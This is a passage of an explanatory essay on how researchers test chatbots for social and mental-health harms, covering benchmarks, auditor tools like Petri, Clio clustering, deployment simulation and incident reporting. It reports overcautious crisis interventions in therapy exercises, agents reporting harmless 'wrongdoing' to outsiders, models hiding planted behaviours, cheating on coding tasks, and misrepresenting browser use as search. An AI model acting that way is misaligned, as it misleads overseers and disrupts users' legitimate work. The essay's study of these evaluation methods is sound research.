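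ImpactBench's main check on its judge shows how much an agreement rate can leave out. Experts reviewed a sample covering 18 of the 809 metrics, and their majority view matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reported value of 0.667 implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, since (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 is 0.667. The judge did much better than chance, but the experts often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, depending on the metric. If two of three experts call a reply harmful and the judge does too, this counts as a match, even though the third expert would have passed the reply. For the most disputed metrics, a better judge wouldn't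 help much until people agree on a definition.

### Can a language model stand in for a user?

Most of these tests also need simulated users. ImpactBench's experts found 81.4% of the sampled conversations realistic, but a realistic-looking conversation can still draw unusual replies from the model. In the Google DeepMind studies of manipulation, the model used manipulative techniques more than twice as often with simulated users as with real people.

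Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published an evaluation in August 2026 in which 157 simulated users in mental health crises held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. To help make the simulated users write more like real ones, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. This is a clever compromise, though it depends on the companies' cooperation.

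Other researchers avoid simulated users by fixing the user's messages in advance. In DistressBench, the user's third message is the same whether the chatbot's second reply was comforting or useless. Every model gets the same test, but the evaluator learns nothing about how a person would have reacted to its replies.

The product people use can also differ from the model researchers test. Many researchers use an API, which lets programmers build a model into their own software, while most people use an app. Transluce got special access to compare the two and found that the apps weren't generally safer, apart from displaying banners with crisis resources. Results can also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that the behaviour of one API endpoint completely reversed between two tests run two months apart.

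### Side effects that researchers have seen

Some of the side effects people worry about from training towards a test have already appeared, but it is harder to show that a test caused them.

Stock referrals are one example. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as therapists in 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients deliberately relive a traumatic memory with a therapist's guidance. The distress is part of the treatment, so a therapist who cuts it short may undo the benefit.

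The models often calmed patients down, offered false reassurance, or inserted crisis resources into a controlled exercise. All four models were nearly perfect at acknowledging distress, but three models' scores for therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 in the most severe cases. Many of these replies would have scored highly on a test based on expressing sympathy and giving a helpline number.

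Suhas and colleagues blame safety training. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the models with versions without it. An ordinary chatbot also can't verify that a conversation is part of real therapy. If a stranger describes wanting to hurt himself, giving him a helpline number is usually right, and a developer might accept some spoiled exercises to make sure the chatbot does so.

Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same response, as Axios reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). For example, a chatbot may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note they asked for. This is still an improvement on older models, which were more likely to write the note without expressing any concern. But an evaluator who counts only referrals would record the response as a success, so the harmful part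 needs a separate score.

Tests may also concentrate attention on the harms they cover. Common Sense Media (2025), an organisation that advises families on technology, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on mental health problems that teenagers have. It found that companies had focused on detecting suicidal thoughts and had improved significantly at it. But the chatbots consistently missed warning signs of other conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

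OpenAI made a similar point about the whole field in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which announced another benchmark, built with more than 80 licensed experts. It said most evaluations had focused on emergencies, which left a gap in what developers knew about other mental health conversations. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, since suicide is the most urgent of these problems and companies would probably have started there even without a test. But the focus on emergencies becomes misleading if good results persuade companies that the work is finished.

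ImpactBench's results fit this pattern. Chatbots showed helpful behaviour in 79.1% of the evaluations on mental and emotional health, an area companies have been testing and working on, but in only 45.9% of those on learning and skills. Testing may not be the main reason for the gap, however. Many students want a chatbot to write their essays for them, so one that makes them do the work would disappoint the people who rate it.

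### Side effects that remain predictions

Critics also worry that chatbots will become colder. A chatbot that gave curt answers, never mentioned feelings and never asked a question would pass most of the checks in a code like EUDAIMONIA's, but it might drive away someone who needed to talk.

So far, there is little evidence that tests for dependence have made chatbots colder. Users complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 was cold, but that was two months before OpenAI published its emotional-reliance test. By August, OpenAI was already trying to reduce flattery, so the complaints may reflect that effort. In DistressBench, the median model met 85% of the compassion criteria, which doesn't suggest that chatbots have become cold towards people in crisis. To find out whether a test makes replies colder, a developer would need to measure warmth in the same model before and after training it to do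 better on that test.

DistressBench could also encourage chatbots to repeat themselves. It scores only the last reply, on the grounds that a step the chatbot took earlier and then dropped doesn't help the user. A chatbot that gives a helpline number in its first reply and then spends two replies listening can lose points for not repeating the number at the end. This may explain much of the difference between the 18% of incomplete cases with no route to help in the final reply and the 5.5% with none in any reply.

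Suppose a checklist has a total weight of 120, with 15 for a crisis line and 10 for a disclaimer. A developer could raise a model's score by up to 21 percentage points (25 ÷ 120) by ending every reply with a standard paragraph containing both, even if the model got no better at understanding people. The disclaimer would be especially tempting to add because most models now leave it out.

Rein and colleagues have made this harder to exploit. Clinicians wrote many of the items to fit a specific conversation, so a generic paragraph won't satisfy them all, and half the conversations are private. The scores are still sensitive to the length of replies, so a developer whose model scores higher on DistressBench should check whether its replies have just become longer.

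Developers could also train a chatbot to behave well only with people who write like simulated users. Models can learn to treat users differently based on small clues, as Williams and colleagues showed when their model singled out people whose favourite colour was red. Nobody has shown that this has happened with the new tests for dependence. A company could check for this by comparing its test results with real conversations from volunteers.

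### Have the tests made chatbots better?

Chatbots have clearly improved in some of the ways that matter most. In Transluce's evaluation, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found almost no cases of the newer models encouraging or helping with suicide. It could test the older models only through an API, so they may have behaved somewhat differently in the apps people used at the time. But that is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because the apps changed the newer models' behaviour so little.

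It is harder to say how much of this is due to tests. Over the same period, families sued OpenAI, states passed laws on companion chatbots, and journalists reported on users in crisis. Any of these could have pushed companies to act.

General progress in AI is a less convincing explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are more capable than Grok-4.7 on a widely used index, yet both violate more of EUDAIMONIA's checks. Letting a Claude model think for longer did not lower its violation rate either, which was 30.8% without extended thinking and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it. The large differences between companies suggest that social behaviour improves when a developer works on it specifically, and to do that the developer needs some way to tell whether a change has helped.

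The timing of Grok's progress gives a rough idea of what a public benchmark might add. In Huang and colleagues' results for real and rewritten messages, Grok-4.3 violated about 38% of all the checks, down from Grok-3's 67%. EUDAIMONIA can't have caused that fall, because Grok-4.3 was already in the results when the benchmark was released in May 2026. The further fall to 14% came in the four months after the release. xAI may have used the benchmark or its rules, or it may just have continued what it was already doing.

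The tests have probably done the most good where the reply itself is the problem, such as when a chatbot tells a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him. Researchers don't need to follow users for a year to know that this reply is harmful. A test that makes such replies rarer helps people, even if its judge is sometimes wrong and its simulated users aren't quite like real ones.

Dependence is harder to reduce this way, because good replies can also bring someone like Jonas back every night.

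## How can evaluators find harms that nobody has named?

OpenAI published its tests for emotional reliance and delusions only after users had experienced both problems. To find the next harm sooner, evaluators need methods that don't start from a list of known failures. They can explore a model without a script before release, or study what happens once people use it. Both methods depend on someone recognising a problem when they see it.

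### Exploring without a script

A person who talks to a model for an afternoon can follow up anything that seems odd, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. OpenAI's testers came to doubt the flattering GPT-4o update this way. But this kind of testing is slow and expensive. Twenty experts working for a week at $100 an hour would cost $80,000, and the company would need them again for the next model.

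Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a language model to explore how another model behaves. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user, invents any documents and tools the situation needs, and adapts to the tested model's replies. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. An LLM judge scores the transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones. Anthropic says testing a new idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

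Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some models, placed as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. In a fixed test that included only serious crimes, the same behaviour might have looked like good judgement.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much automated auditors miss by training 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. An investigator model questioned each one and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, its guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs, compared with 30.9% when it also had Petri's transcripts. With the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, the rate was 58.0%.

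Petri's default seeds mostly described opportunities for sabotage, which affected what the investigator found. With Petri, it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but its successes with a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, but people still had to come up with them.

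The investigator reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through ordinary chat because the models displayed them openly. That is encouraging for anyone worried about companion chatbots. However, the investigator knew that a behaviour had been planted and the researchers knew what it was, whereas in a real audit nobody knows how many problems remain.

An auditor also finds more when someone tells it what to look for. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to study reward hacking, which in their tests meant cheating on impossible coding tasks. When they gave the auditor records of the target model's behavior on a similar benchmark, the average cheating score for one pair of models rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a 10-point scale. A summary of the benchmark alone produced most of that increase.

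This is a problem for finding harms that nobody has described yet, although the increase disappeared when the researchers framed the task differently. It also makes Petri's scores a poor guide to how often a behavior occurs in real use. A transcript in which a model does something harmful is still worth reading, whatever the average score.

### Reading the clusters first

Real conversations contain situations that no tester would invent. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns in these conversations without staff reading them all. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and another model writes a title and summary for each. Analysts read the summaries and only then decide which clusters to investigate.

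The method is cheap, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, and it has found abuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so it can miss a rare but serious harm. It also can't show what people did after they closed the chat. And although analysts don't fix the clusters in advance, they do choose the question used to group the conversations. If they ask about the topic, Jonas's evening conversations might end up in a cluster about student life.

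Asking what went wrong creates the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its summaries, so it may describe a reply that agrees with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore recommends using clusters to learn what kinds of things happen, and a separate classifier with fixed categories to count them.

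In a pilot, Anthropic (2026) let three outside teams use about 250,000 conversations each to study their own questions. The Stanford team found that in over half of its conversations, people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Anthropic says the teams pursued research it would not have thought to design.

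The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August. It calls the process slow and resource-intensive, partly because staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. The outside teams couldn't read the conversations, which made mistakes hard to catch. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

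Users face a privacy risk too. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real system, and its outside privacy auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues don't think that audit rules the attack out.

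### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Clio applies to models that people are already using. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses real conversations to test a new model before release. It takes conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated check searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and LLM judges count the known kinds. After release, OpenAI can repeat the counts on real traffic to check its forecasts.

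The replayed conversations are more typical than prompts chosen for their difficulty, and models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and close to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

The best evidence that the method can find an unnamed problem is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught this before release. But they ran the search after release, and calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. The search also looked only for misaligned behaviour, so it would be unlikely to flag a kind reply to a lonely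 student.

The method's forecasts are useful, but their accuracy varies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several models. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

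Taken together across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the method only to forecast rates for categories of disallowed content that the company had already listed. It predicts, for example, that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The card also reports a median error of 1.2 times, which measures how faithful the replay is, not how accurate the GPT-5.6 forecasts are. OpenAI calculated it by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with that model's real rates.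 OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

Once a company has built the system, replaying more conversations mainly takes computing power. OpenAI doesn't expect the system to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a developer would need about 600,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

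OpenAI uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats. This protects privacy, but users may choose temporary chats for the subjects they find most embarrassing. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a different reply would have changed what happened next.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of this method using public conversations. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

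### What can a complaint establish?

Some harms never appear in a conversation, so someone has to report them. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI like those in health care and transport. Drug safety is a useful comparison because medicines, like AI systems, reach the public before anyone knows all their effects. A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000.

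After a drug is approved, doctors, patients and manufacturers can send in what regulators call spontaneous reports. In each one, the person reporting describes something bad that happened to someone who took the drug, and that they suspect is connected to it. Such a report can be enough to start an investigation, especially when the problem is unusual. In 1961, doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects partly because the defects were normally so rare.

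Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of liver failure in people who took a new drug. HTEC's *The Human Factor in Safety Vigilance*, a technology company's blog post, cites a review suggesting that perhaps 6% to 10% of adverse drug reactions are ever reported. If that held here, the 40 reports would represent about 400 to 670 cases. If two million people had taken the drug, that would be between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 3,000 of them. But several people may have reported the same case, and some patients would have had liver failure without the drug.

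Regulators can look for a warning sign even if they don't know how many people took the drug:

reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the problem ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 40 of 1,000 reports about the new drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 about other drugs, the ratio is 4% ÷ 0.5% = 8. That would justify a proper study, but it wouldn't prove that the drug caused liver failure, since doctors might be prescribing it to people who already had liver disease, or a news story might have prompted more reports.

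Someone could make the same calculation for complaints that a chatbot had come between a user and their friends. It would require a shared database with consistent categories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has helped lay the foundations for an international reporting framework. But AI still lacks much of what makes drug reports useful:

| | Drugs | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
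| Number of people exposed | Prescriptions and sales allow an estimate | Companies hold the figures and rarely publish them by type of use |
| Duty to report | Manufacturers must pass on serious cases | The EU and California require reports of some serious incidents from developers of the most advanced models |
| What the person used | The report can name the drug and dose | The model may have changed without notice |
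| Follow-up | Regulators can seek medical records and require further studies | Investigators may have only the user's account and some screenshots |

Not knowing how many people were exposed is called the denominator problem. An article in Tech Policy Press on AI in health care points out that the same harms give a different rate depending on whether they are divided by AI-assisted decisions or by patient visits. For a chatbot, the choice might be between users and conversations. If Jonas has ninety conversations and loses touch with his sister once, the rate is one harm per user or one per ninety conversations. The article also notes that even an accurate rate can't show that AI caused the harm.

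Reports can arrive late even when the law requires them. HTEC cites a study of medical devices in which nearly 30% of manufacturers' mandatory reports were late, and 9.1% arrived more than 180 days after the deadline. AI developers may release several new models in that time.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) list the choices that designers of a reporting system face, including who may report, which incidents count and what happens after a report. Accepting reports from relatives and teachers would help identify dependence, because users may see nothing wrong. But a report made without the user's knowledge could expose private details, so the system should not require a name or a transcript.

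### Who gets to propose a harm?

People who work with users may be able to name a harm before there is any incident to report. A school counsellor might know that new students often withdraw in the sixth or seventh week, and a teacher might notice that pupils no longer ask each other for help. Developers could ask these people what worries them before deciding what to test.

Rismani and colleagues found that about 90% of the 791 measures in their review concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Seven other principles, including dignity, solidarity and autonomy, shared the rest. Counsellors or parents might well have chosen a different balance.

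There is some evidence that outsiders help, such as the weaknesses that clinicians' checklists exposed in DistressBench. But Scale AI had already chosen the harm those clinicians worked on, so this better supports asking them how to score a harm than asking them which harms to test.

People on such a panel will disagree. Suppose a developer asks four counsellors, four teachers and four students whether a chatbot should mention the benefits of going out when a lonely user turns down an invitation. All four counsellors say yes, two teachers agree, and none of the students do. The total of six out of 12 looks like general uncertainty, but the counsellors and students hold opposite views. The developer should therefore publish each group's results as well as the total.

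Part of this disagreement is factual. The counsellors may believe that such a reply helps people keep their friends, while the students expect users to ignore it. A trial could show who is right. If the trial found that the reply helped a little but annoyed many people, the panel would still have to decide whether the benefit was worth the annoyance.

The developer could also measure any harm that three of the 12 people consider serious, but require broader agreement before training the model to behave differently. A small group could then get its concern investigated without imposing its preferences on everyone. Paying 12 people $500 each for two meetings would cost $6,000, and the meetings might cause a month's delay. The developer would still choose whom to invite, so it should include people who have stopped using the chatbot.

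### Letting a doubt stop a release

Finding an unfamiliar harm is of little use if the developer ignores it because it has no score. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to act on testers' judgements, which gives testers something like a veto.

How much time a company would lose by pausing for warnings depends on how often testers raise false alarms. At the invented rates used earlier for the GPT-4o update, a company that considered 20 candidates a year would expect one to be seriously sycophantic and would get about 4.6 warnings, most of them false alarms. Pausing three days for each warning would take about 14 days a year, and testers would have an 80% chance of flagging the bad candidate. Whether the company then stopped that candidate would depend on what it did during the pause.

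A tester might also object just because they dislike a model's style. The company could require a written reason with example conversations, and limit the pause unless further testing supported the concern. Whoever is responsible for the launch date shouldn't decide whether to resume. Outsiders could judge whether the veto worked if the company published how many warnings it received and what it did about them.

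### Keeping some measures back

A new measure also loses value if developers use it to train models or choose between them. Suppose a developer has 16 versions of a chatbot that all encourage dependence in 5% of conversations, and tests each version on 400 conversations. By chance alone, the version with the lowest measured rate would be expected to score about 3.1%. If the developer released that version, its expected rate in new conversations would still be 5%.

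A held-out measure avoids this because the developer doesn't use it for training or selection. Evaluators can also use held-out measures to judge which ordinary tests to trust. OpenAI found in internal testing that gains on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of health conversations, predicted gains on other held-out evaluations much better than gains on the older HealthBench tests did. The company now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress.

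If a model fails a held-out measure and the developer trains it until it passes, the measure is no longer held out. The developer can instead try to fix the broader problem and check the result with a new measure, but this takes time and money. An outside organisation could keep the questions private and report only the results. Anthropic has handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs to make it independent, but Petri doesn't fill this role because its scenarios are public and any developer can train on them.

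### When would someone have noticed Jonas?

The earliest chance to find the harm came before Jonas arrived at university. If the developer had asked a student counsellor what might go wrong, the counsellor could have described a first-year student who gradually stops going out. An auditor model could have played that student over many simulated evenings and shown that the chatbot rarely encouraged him to see anyone. This would have been evidence only about the chatbot's behaviour.

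In October, a search for clusters might have shown that many students were talking to the chatbot late at night. It would not have shown that Jonas was doing so every night, because Anthropic's studies use separate random samples and don't follow people over time. A company could follow individual accounts, but many users would reasonably object.

Deployment simulation would have helped only if the developer had thought to count how often the chatbot encouraged people to accept invitations. The developer could then have compared the new model with the old one before release. Without that count, the reply about the pub quiz would have looked fine.

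Jonas's sister would probably have noticed in November, after two or three Sundays without a call. She might have blamed his workload, or not known about the chatbot. If she had known and sent in a report, an investigator would have had a reason to look for similar cases, but no proof of what caused this one.

A survey of volunteers could have picked up the change at about the same time. If Jonas had answered monthly questions about his contact with other people, his answers would have changed by late November. If the developer had sent questionnaires only in September and December, it would have learned of the change after term had ended. With a comparison group, the developer could also have estimated how much the chatbot contributed to such changes on average, but it would not have learned why Jonas in particular stopped ringing his sister.
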